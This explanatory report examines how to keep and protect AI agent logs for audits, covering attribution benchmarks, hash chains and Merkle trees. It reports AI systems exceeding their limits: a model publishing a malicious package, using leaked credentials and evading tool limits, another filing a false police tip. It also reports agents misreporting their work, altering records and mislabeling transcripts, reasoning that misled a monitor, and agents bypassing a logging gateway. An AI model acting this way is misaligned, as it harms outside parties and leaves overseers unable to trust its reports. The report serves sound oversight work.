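*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Each log records a failed task, and the challenge is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

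Three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes on each, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. When an agent had browsed the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. With a stored copy of each page, they could have checked this even if the website had changed.

Models did much worse. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2%. On the shorter logs, a model that read the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero.

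Newer models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In a test in *ReCast* (2026), three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, went through logs one step at a time and found the decisive step in 11 to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs.

Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a benchmark that records both. Removing the inputs and other metadata lowered accuracy from 62% to 51% for identifying the responsible agent and from 28% to 16% for identifying the step. Without a record of what was in an agent's context, an investigator can't easily tell whether the agent misread a supplier's account number or never received it.

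Even a complete log may not prove what caused a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who only reads a finished log can't tell the cause from what merely happened alongside it. It proposes restoring the agent to the moment before the mistake, changing one thing in its history, and running it again. For the invoice payment, an investigator could restore the session to line 7 and give the agent a supplier record that displays the account number more clearly. That requires the original record, so nobody could run the experiment from the trimmed log.

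### What investigators miss without tool results

Investigators often fail even with complete logs, so a fair test of shortening has to compare full and reduced versions of the same log. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) did this with software-generated logs of agents that had to update a particular record. In the faulty runs, one component picked a reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component followed the reference and updated that record without any error, and a final check caught the mistake.

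Five models examined several versions of these logs. One version kept the order of events and the name and arguments of each tool call, but left out what the tools returned. With this version, the models still identified failed runs almost perfectly, but their accuracy in identifying the step where the fault began was at most 0.5%. With the full logs, that accuracy was between 33.8% and 97.2%, depending on the model.

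Missing tool results can't explain the whole drop, because this version also left out other content, including which reference the component had picked. Removing that choice alone reduced accuracy to zero. The session distiller and similar tools keep the agent's messages, where such a choice might appear, so accuracy should be higher with their logs.

In another way, the test was easier than many audits, because a final check had already recorded that something was wrong. The Northfield log has no such record, so an auditor with the trimmed version might not know there was a failure to investigate.

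A reviewer may also name a cause without enough evidence. Zhu and Pu created pairs of logs in which different faults left the same visible record. Two of the five models named a single cause every time, even with a prompt designed to stop them from answering when the evidence was insufficient.

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports that when researchers garbled or truncated the record of a failed task, the model meant to learn from the failure tended to blame the record and ignore the real mistake. A detector flagged this kind of explanation in 119 of 150 cases with damaged records and 20 of 150 with intact ones.

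### Recording each transfer of information

Ordinary session logs also omit some information even before anyone trims them. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe that an agent's information is spread across four places: the context window, the session history, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside world of files and websites. They call each movement between these places a state transfer. Examples include reading a tool output, compacting the context, saving a memory, taking an action, handing work to a subagent and rolling back to an earlier state.

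A transfer can let in something unchecked, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. It can also lose something in rewriting, as when a summary leaves out a user's constraint, or restore an earlier state incompletely. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness, rather than the model, write a short record at every transfer, because the model might misreport what it read or why it acted. Each record says where the information came from, how far to trust it, who approved the action, and which checks the harness ran. Hashes link the records so that later tampering is detectable.

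At each compaction, the harness would record which identifiers and which of the user's constraints the summary kept or dropped. It would also store the full transcript's hash and a pointer to the transcript. A program can find missing identifiers by matching text, but a constraint may survive in different words, so a model has to check the constraints. The harness would keep that model's prompt and answer for an auditor to inspect.

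If the harness in the invoice example treated account numbers as identifiers, this record would show that the summary had dropped both 7720 and 3158. The auditor would then have to open the full transcript to see what the numbers meant, so the design depends on keeping that transcript.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a deliberate fault. There were six kinds of fault, with 20 runs of each:

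- hidden instructions in a tool output, with a forged source;
- a user's constraint lost in compaction;
- a stored memory that had lost the limits on its use;
- an old approval that the agent used again after a rollback;
- a rollback that left abandoned steps in the model server's cache;
- a subagent that broke its permissions or the rules on untrusted data.

They compared their records with two simpler kinds of log. One followed OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing what software does, and the other contained only tool calls.

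| What the log recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Responsible step found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenTelemetry events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

They also removed parts of the full records to see which ones mattered. The system found the responsible step in 48.3% of faulty runs when the records lacked the links between each transfer's inputs and outputs, in 65.0% when they lacked approvals and cache identifiers, and in 83.3% when they lacked the notes on what each rewrite had changed.

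The tool-call log that Shah and Kathrotia tested was modeled on a security firewall that checks each call before it runs. They didn't test a session log with its outputs removed, so the gap between 16.7% and 98.3% doesn't measure the effect of deleting tool outputs. An ordinary session log with every output intact might also miss a reused approval or a stale cache, because neither has to appear in a tool output. Conversely, Shah and Kathrotia's own records hold mostly labels and hashes, with the outputs stored elsewhere.

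Shah and Kathrotia also chose both the faults and the record format, and the two match closely. The tool-call log caught 16.7% of the 120 faulty runs. That is exactly 20 runs, the size of one fault category, so the log may have caught one kind of fault every time and the others never. Removing the notes on rewrites reduced the number of faulty runs caught by 18, close to the 20 in which compaction had lost a constraint. The experiment shows that a harness can find these faults if it records the right details, but not how often they occur in real use or how well the records would work on faults chosen by someone else. Shah and Kathrotia say the system still needs testing on live agents.

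None of the six faults involves an agent misreading correct data, which is what happened with the Northfield invoice. The supplier record came from the right database and was transferred without error. An auditor could use the transfer records to find the lookup, but would need the stored output to see the mistake.

Shah and Kathrotia are only partly right to infer from the ConPACT results and the JetBrains study that rewriting loses constraints more than shortening does. The ConPACT method that keeps the last five turns rewrites nothing, but it lost almost every constraint because the user had stated them before those turns. The JetBrains placeholders avoided this loss because they replaced tool outputs and left the user's messages unchanged.

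The records are small and quick to write. They average 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte, compared with 70 MB for the session log that led ithiria894 to build the distiller. Writing a record typically takes 12 to 22 microseconds, or 82 for a compaction. These figures exclude the model checks and the storage of the full transcripts.

### Reviewing a long log without deleting it

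One argument for shortening a log is that nobody will read the full version anyway. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that one coding model averaged 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, so the total probably counts the same history each time the harness resent it, and the log itself would be much shorter. It would still be far too long to read casually, and the Who&When results suggest that models also perform poorly on long logs.

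There is good evidence that a shorter view helps a model find the cause of a failure. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers first filtered out irrelevant details but kept the context in which each agent had been called. The filter improved all six methods they tested, and the best combination found the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the responsible step in 50.0%.

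That filter works on a log of a known failure, and the original log is still available if the filter removes too much. A trimming tool has to decide what is irrelevant before anyone knows what they will need to find out.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) takes a similar approach for human reviewers. Its program runs beside a coding agent and copies the agent's transcript unchanged. A model then groups the entries into steps and phases and draws labeled links between them to show that a command used a file, a test checked a change, or a result supports a claim. The reviewer starts from the agent's final claim, follows the links back to the evidence, and opens the original entry.

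In one of the paper's two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks. Its final message reported one passing test run. The graph showed that after the function passed its first tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing data, then added a safeguard and another test. A reviewer could also see from the graph which test covered which behavior, which the final message didn't explain.

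Two examples are too few to show that reviewers find more errors this way, and Kim and colleagues didn't run a study with users. They warn that the model may draw the wrong links or miss some, and describe the graph as "an audit aid rather than a source of truth". Because the transcript is intact, a reviewer can check whether a mistake came from the agent or from the graph. The graphs in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also link back to the original entries, though a model reads them instead of a person.

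For the Northfield payment, the agent claims that the details match. A graph of this kind could link that claim to the invoice on line 4 and the supplier record on line 6. In the trimmed log, both links would lead to "[output removed]".

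## What changes when the logged system is a learned model

"[output removed]" would matter much less if an ordinary payment program had handled the Northfield invoice. If the program's code made a payment only when the two account numbers were equal, an auditor could work out from the entry "Details match" and the version of the code that the program had compared two equal numbers, even if the log no longer contained either one. An auditor who doubted this could run the same code on the same invoice and supplier record. Companies can therefore often discard the intermediate outputs of ordinary software, with exceptions such as programs that use random numbers or read a database that has since changed.

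When an agent writes "Details match", the auditor can't draw the same conclusion. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to a rule among them that allows a payment only if the account numbers match. In the Northfield example, the agent wrote that line after reading two different account numbers.

### Why a second run may give another answer

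A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model had a 3% chance of misjudging the Northfield details. An auditor who reran that step 20 times would have a 54% chance (0.97 to the power of 20) of never seeing the mistake, and might wrongly conclude that something else had caused the payment.

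Developers can often switch off the random choice, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Two runs can still differ, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the total. If each result is rounded to three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A provider's server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterward may change.

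Horace He (2025) measured this effect at Thinking Machines Lab in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With random sampling switched off, an open model answered the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. Customers of a commercial model usually can't make this change, because the provider runs the server.

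A rerun also needs the same model, and providers commonly withdraw models within a few years of release. An outside auditor who must keep a file for seven years can't assume the model will still be available.

The model's settings matter as well. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version, prompt templates and sampling settings were in use, and who had approved them. These details are often scattered across configuration files, experiment records and emails. None of these details is a tool output, so a log could contain every tool output in full and still lack what a rerun requires.

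Even the exact text sent to the model may not be its whole input. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a server kept stored calculations from steps the agent had abandoned. These calculations changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server holds a session's state between requests, and commercial providers may not let customers see that state.

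Rerunning the model in a perfect copy of the setup would still show only what it tends to do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, an internal research model realized its target was real and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so someone who had only the reruns would think it probably hadn't stopped.

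### What the model read, and when

Researchers can partly look inside a model, but not well enough to replace a record of what it read. Anthropic's investigators used one tool that describes a model's internal activity in paragraphs of text, and another that measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a given word. The first tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and the second produces only scores for single words. The investigators treated agreement between the two as meaningful evidence but still found it hard to interpret with confidence. Both tools also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

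That leaves the input as the main evidence of why an agent acted, and its order matters as well as its content. In one experiment, investigators inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped its out-of-scope behavior immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the input, and stopped in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

A payment agent might likewise follow a company's payment policy right after reading it but neglect it several lookups later. An auditor who finds the policy in the log therefore knows that the agent read it, but not how much it influenced the agent's later actions. To test that, the auditor would also need the outputs of the lookups in between, exactly as the model received them.

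### Statements by the system under audit

Trimming keeps the agent's messages, and some tools also keep part of its reasoning (the text a model writes for itself before it acts). An auditor who relies on either is relying on statements by the system under audit.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from agent work.

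The September assessment is closer to an audit. Its most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5 and has a transcript of nearly 1,900 actions. To reach its target, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

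On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Its investigators showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the same model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified such evidence for three actions (1%), treated the outputs as part of the simulation for 72%, and did not address the question for 27%.

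Part of that gap may have an innocent explanation. The copies answered a direct question without the earlier context, whereas the original model's instructions had stated that it had no internet access, which may have changed how it interpreted what it saw.

In a second, more troubling experiment, the investigators went back to action 67, when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding material to make the internet look more clearly real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, more doubt should have made it more cautious. It dropped its original route only when the output explicitly said that the host was on the public internet, and in 22%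 of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

These experiments are limited because they used one transcript, other models graded most of the results, and a model invented the tool outputs for steps that never happened. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Even so, the results show that an auditor shouldn't treat an agent's stated reason as the cause of what it did.

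A trimmed version of the Mythos 5 log would have kept the statements about a simulation and deleted much of the evidence against them. Anthropic had the transcripts in July and still reached a conclusion it later withdrew, so a full record doesn't guarantee a correct reading. But without the tool outputs, Anthropic couldn't have run the comparison that helped correct the mistake.

Automated reviewers can be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The monitor flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Trimming removes the tool outputs and leaves the reviewer with the reasoning, which can mislead them.

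### Reports of work that never happened

Agents also make false claims about their own work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a test that removed the images from questions about charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI also estimated that 4.8% of o3's responses in real ChatGPT use were deceptive in some way, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning mode.

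The newer model did much better, and these rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The test is still a good illustration of what trimming removes. Someone with only the question and the answer would see a plausible description of a chart, and would need the model's full input to find out that there was no chart.

Anthropic has also published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. Mislabeling matters for audits because companies increasingly use models to review logs that are too long for people to read. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to search for further incidents. If a reviewing model mislabels a log, a person can correct the label only by checking the log.

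### Reasoning that the customer never receives

Anthropic's investigators could read Mythos 5's reasoning because they work for the company that runs the model, but customers often get less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and showed users a summary. With its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic also began returning a summary, written by a different model, along with the full reasoning in encrypted form. The harness sends the encrypted text back so the model can continue from it, but the customer can't read it. OpenAI's encrypted compaction item likewise stores the history of the agent's actions in a form the customer can't read.

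A customer's log may therefore contain one model's summary of another model's reasoning, and that reasoning may not reflect what influenced the action. Tool outputs are more dependable because they usually pass through the customer's own harness as plain text, except when the provider runs the tool on its own servers. Deleting readable outputs while keeping a summary of hidden reasoning leaves a company with the weaker evidence.

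The encrypted text is worth keeping because the provider might agree to decrypt it in a dispute, though it could refuse or might no longer have the key. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and has published the Mythos 5 transcript. An ordinary customer disputing an $18,400 payment is unlikely to get that much help.

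### Why a summary belongs with what it replaced

After compaction, an agent works from the summary, so the summary becomes evidence of why the agent did what it did next. Mythos 5's context went through two compactions, at about actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic's investigators paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the transcript | Answers that acknowledged possible real-world impact |
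| --- | --- |
| Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package | About 88% at the peak |
| From about action 250 to the first compaction | About 5 to 25% |
| Between the two compactions | Near zero |
| After the second compaction | About 40%, then about 30% |

The model published its package at about action 1,400, during the period when it almost never acknowledged any real-world impact. The first summary may have stated as fact that the internet was simulated, or left out signs that it was real. The percentages alone aren't enough to determine this, so an investigator would have to compare each summary with the actions it replaced and then rerun the model with different versions of the summaries.

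For that comparison, an investigator needs the summary to see what the model was working from at action 1,400, and the original entries to check whether the summary was accurate.

The summary may also come from a model other than the agent's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists compactions among the routine jobs suited to its cheapest small model. An auditor therefore needs to know which model wrote the summary and what prompt it received.

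### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a set of less severe cases, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- using a software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data;
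- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the submission, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

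Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A trimmed log would have been almost as useful. Trimming would normally keep the instructions and the text typed into the form, and no one needs the original page to know that a language model hadn't witnessed anything on a street in Philadelphia. Anthropic also pointed out that the page contained no description of a perpetrator for anyone to match, which a reader could check only against the page itself.

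Tool outputs matter more in another case. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 took valid access tokens from the settings file of a local government's online property map and used them to send its own requests to the map's server. A log trimmed of tool outputs could still show that the model opened the file and later used a token. It wouldn't show that the token came from the file, or whether the file contained a warning against using it.

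The tip was in the logs for 72 days before Anthropic found it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police had no reason to look for it. Anthropic told them nine or ten days after finding it, on October 7 according to press reports or October 8 according to Anthropic, which says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

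The delay came from gaps in Anthropic's search, not from missing records. Anthropic had begun a review in July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. The review examined 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), but those were cybersecurity tests, and the false tip came from a different kind of run. The review also missed some cybersecurity runs with internet access. Anthropic didn't find the fourth hacking incident, which dated from January, until August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR.

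Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Trimming tool output would have weakened the scan, because some addresses appear only there.

A 30-day retention limit like Claude Code's default would have deleted the log of the false tip on August 17, six weeks before Anthropic found the tip. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum would have kept that log long enough, but not the log of the January incident.

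### The comparison with human decision-makers

Companies audit human decisions without a record of everything the person read. If a clerk had paid the Northfield invoice, an auditor would check the invoice, the supplier record and the approval, but wouldn't expect a recording of the clerk's screen. Demanding the equivalent from an agent may therefore seem unfair.

An auditor can question the clerk, but people don't reliably report their own reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and then asked participants why they had made their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and many explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

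A model's answers to questions are no better as evidence, because the model generates each one anew from the transcript and the question. When Anthropic's investigators framed their question to Mythos 5 as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

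Still, the investigators said they trusted the model's reasoning and its follow-up answers more than their other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. An auditor has good reason to ask an agent questions, as long as the auditor treats the answers as leads to check against the record.

The clerk and the agent differ more clearly in memory. The clerk might remember that the supplier record listed an account ending in 3158, or that a caller had pressed for quick payment. A model generally keeps nothing from a session except what the harness gives it again. If an auditor gives the model the trimmed Northfield log and asks why the agent paid, the model will read "Details match" and may well repeat it. It has no access to the account number, which the harness deleted.

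If the log keeps the full input, an auditor can rerun the disputed step with a clearer version of the supplier record. This is impossible with a clerk, who would remember the record from the first time. If the agent makes the mistake in 30 of 100 runs with the original record and in 2 of 100 with the account number at the top, the layout is probably a large part of the problem, and the company can fix it. The result wouldn't prove what caused the original payment, but it would be better evidence than either the clerk's explanation or the agent's.

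Audit trails for human work don't include everything a clerk reads, partly because recording it would be expensive and intrusive. An agent's harness, by contrast, already handles every tool output as data. When the stakes are high enough, people are recorded at work too, as in airliner cockpits.

An auditor can sometimes check an agent's work without a complete copy of what the agent read. An auditor can check a clerk's payment because the invoice and the supplier record still exist somewhere else. A log that points to the exact version of each would allow the same check on an agent, provided it also shows how much of that version reached the model.

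## Storing the full record so that changes can be detected

A log that points to the exact version of a supplier record helps an auditor only if that version still exists and nobody has changed it. Auditors can't check this with most agent logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found protection against silent edits in only two of the approaches it surveyed. The message IDs that link the lines of a Claude Code session file don't depend on the content, so someone could change an account number without changing any ID.

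Techniques for detecting such edits are much older than agents. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described audit logs in which hashes link the entries, so an intruder who takes over a computer can't secretly change what it logged earlier. In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how to prove that a log contains an entry without handing over the whole log. The same year, Di Ma and Gene Tsudik named the "truncation attack", in which someone deletes the newest entries. Recent designs apply this work to agents.

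### Who writes the log, and when

The harness should write the log instead of the model, as Shah and Kathrotia propose. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness stores a receipt for each tool call before passing the output to the model. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The harness signs it with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

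An agent that can run commands on the same machine might still edit the log or find the key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) therefore puts the log on a separate server, called a gateway, for which the agent has no credentials. The gateway approves or refuses each tool call and logs its decision, but it can log only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent products whose own file, command and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

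A record kept by someone else can expose such gaps. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. Zhao recommends a second writer for every important type of action, such as the mail server that delivers an agent's emails. The company's bank already keeps a second record of payments, so its statement would show the $18,400 paid to the account ending 7720 even if the agent's log didn't. The supplier lookup may have no second record unless the database logs the queries it receives.

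Timing also matters, because a crash can lose entries that haven't reached the disk. Suppose an agent issues a $450 refund and the log's database crashes before saving the entry. Shaw (2026) gives this example in *No Decision Without a Record*, and describes a gateway that therefore saves each decision to disk before it answers the agent. Shaw ran the gateway 70 times, mostly with deliberate faults such as crashes and full storage, and every decision it returned was in the log. In a comparison setup, the database confirmed entries before they had reached the disk, and crashes lost 7 decisions over five runs.

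Saving first took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. On a laptop, one customer's log could handle about 58 decisions a second, which is ample for an agent that pays invoices. A bigger problem for auditors is that the gateway logs permission to act, which doesn't prove that the action happened. In 287 cases, the log contained a decision that the client never received. The harness therefore needs to write a second entry when the tool returns its output.

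An organization also has to decide what the agent may do when logging fails. Shaw's system can either refuse the call or let it run and save a marker that it ran without a decision. Refusing makes sense for payments, but stopping every file read could cause more disruption than it is worth.

### Storing large outputs separately

Screenshots and long files make a log slow to search. The harness can save them elsewhere and write only their location, size and hash into the log. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns data of any length into 32 bytes. An auditor can check a stored output, such as Northfield's 6,200-character supplier record, against the hash in the log.

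A hash can confirm a copy of a deleted output from another source, though it can't restore the output itself. If the company finds a database backup containing exactly the text the agent received, the hashes will match, but a single extra space would make them differ.

Some designs keep only the hash. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that bars raw tool outputs from audit records to protect privacy. An organization that needs the outputs must keep them in a separate system, but the format doesn't require organizations to keep them. A log could follow the format and contain neither the account on the invoice nor the one on file.

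Hashes also protect privacy less well than Sharif suggests. Sharif writes that a hash of the content "cannot be reversed", but anyone can guess the content, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. If an output consists of four digits, a computer can try all 10,000 possibilities in a fraction of a second. A long record is also vulnerable if someone knows everything in it except one number. In the draft's worked example, the hash for the input to a sanctions check is recognizable as the hash of the word "test", and the hash for the agent's reasoning as the hash of the digit 1.

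A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test a guess about the output. The auditor also needs the key to check an output. The receipts described earlier use a keyed hash for the signature but an ordinary hash for the output, so people can still discover a short output by testing guesses.

A hash, keyed or not, is little help if a forger can replace it along with the output. The log entry that contains the hash therefore needs its own protection.

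### Linking entries in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. Shaw's gateway uses this formula:

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the text of entry *i*, *hᵢ₋₁* is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*. Before hashing, the software writes every entry in a standard form, because the same data with its fields in a different order would produce a different hash.

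SHA-256 is impractical to calculate by hand, so the table uses a simpler hash that adds the previous hash to the number in the entry, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last four digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. In the last column, someone has changed the supplier's account from 3158 to 7720 to hide the wrong payment.

| Entry | Number in the entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
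| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Invoice | 7720 | 4040 | 4040 |
| 2. Supplier record | 3158, changed to 7720 | 0386 | 2320 |
| 3. Payment | 7720 | 6742 | 0280 |
| 4. Payment reference | 88213 | 4685 | 9451 |

If the forger changes only the account number, verification fails at entry 2, because the log still contains 0386 and the new calculation gives 2320. Replacing that hash moves the failure to entry 3. To avoid detection, the forger has to replace every hash from entry 2 onward. In the toy version, the forger could easily choose a number that gives the same hash, but nobody knows how to find two different entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

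Someone who controls the whole log can quickly replace all those hashes. The new chain is consistent and ends in 9451, so only someone who had kept the original 4685 could tell that anything had changed.

Entries missing from the end of a log are just as hard to notice. If someone deletes entry 4, the remaining three still verify. In Shaw's comparison setup, every chain verified despite the seven lost decisions. Ojewale and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that auditors can replay a hash chain to confirm that nobody has truncated a log.

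A hash chain computed after trimming will verify, but it provides no evidence of what the trimming removed. The same is true of a hash of an already trimmed file. The harness therefore has to hash the original output when it arrives and trim only a separate working copy.

### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To check entry 2 against the last hash in the chain, an auditor needs every later entry. In a log with a million entries of 512 bytes each, the auditor might have to read about 512 MB, including many payments unrelated to the audit.

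A Merkle tree avoids this. The harness hashes each entry separately, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, is left. For four entries with hashes A, B, C and D, it hashes A with B and C with D, then hashes the two results together.

To prove that the supplier record was entry 2 without showing the other three entries, the company gives the auditor the entry, hash A and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, combines it with A, combines the result with the hash of C and D, and compares the final hash with the root.

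Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, and 20 halvings reduce 1,048,576 to 1. The proof for one entry among a million is therefore about 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) puts one byte in front of each log entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. This prevents a forger from passing off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

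A Merkle proof shows that an entry is in the tree, but not that the tree contains every entry. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with receipts signed by the services an agent contacts. The agent's owner can verify each receipt that the log's operator returns, but can't see which ones the operator left out. The owner can find the omitted receipts by downloading and searching the whole log, but this takes a lot of resources and doesn't reveal events that nobody logged.

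### Giving the root to an outsider

A company that controls its whole log can recompute the tree as easily as the chain, but once an outsider has a copy of the root, the company can't do so unnoticed. The root is only 32 bytes long, and if the tree has many entries, the outsider can't learn anything useful from the root about what the company paid.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists several places to record the root hash: a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time; a transparency log (a public append-only list); or a blockchain. The first two require the parties to a dispute to have agreed on a service they all trust. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) argues that a public blockchain is worth its cost when there is no such agreement. It considers a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A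 company with an outside auditor could simply email the auditor the root hash every day.

The outsider's copy protects only entries written before the company sent it. In Shaw's tests, up to several hundred recent entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed root. A company could also delay sending a root while it edits the log. The outsider therefore needs a schedule for when roots are due and should ask about any that are late.

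### Locking the files

Write-once storage, one of the two methods the SEC accepts, prevents edits. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* recommends Amazon S3 Object Lock in compliance mode for audit trails required for compliance. In this mode, not even the account's administrator can overwrite or delete a stored version of a file before its retention period ends. The harness can't add lines to a locked version, so it has to save the log as a series of files and lock each one when it is complete.

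AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for 1 to 7 years. A tool output that explains a payment, such as a supplier record, belongs in the compliance log, though developers may think of it as debugging data.

AWS also advises removing personal data before the log reaches storage. If the filter treats bank account numbers as personal data, it will remove both 7720 and 3158. The lock protects whatever the harness writes, including a trimmed log, so it will then preserve a log that can't be used to detect the fraud.

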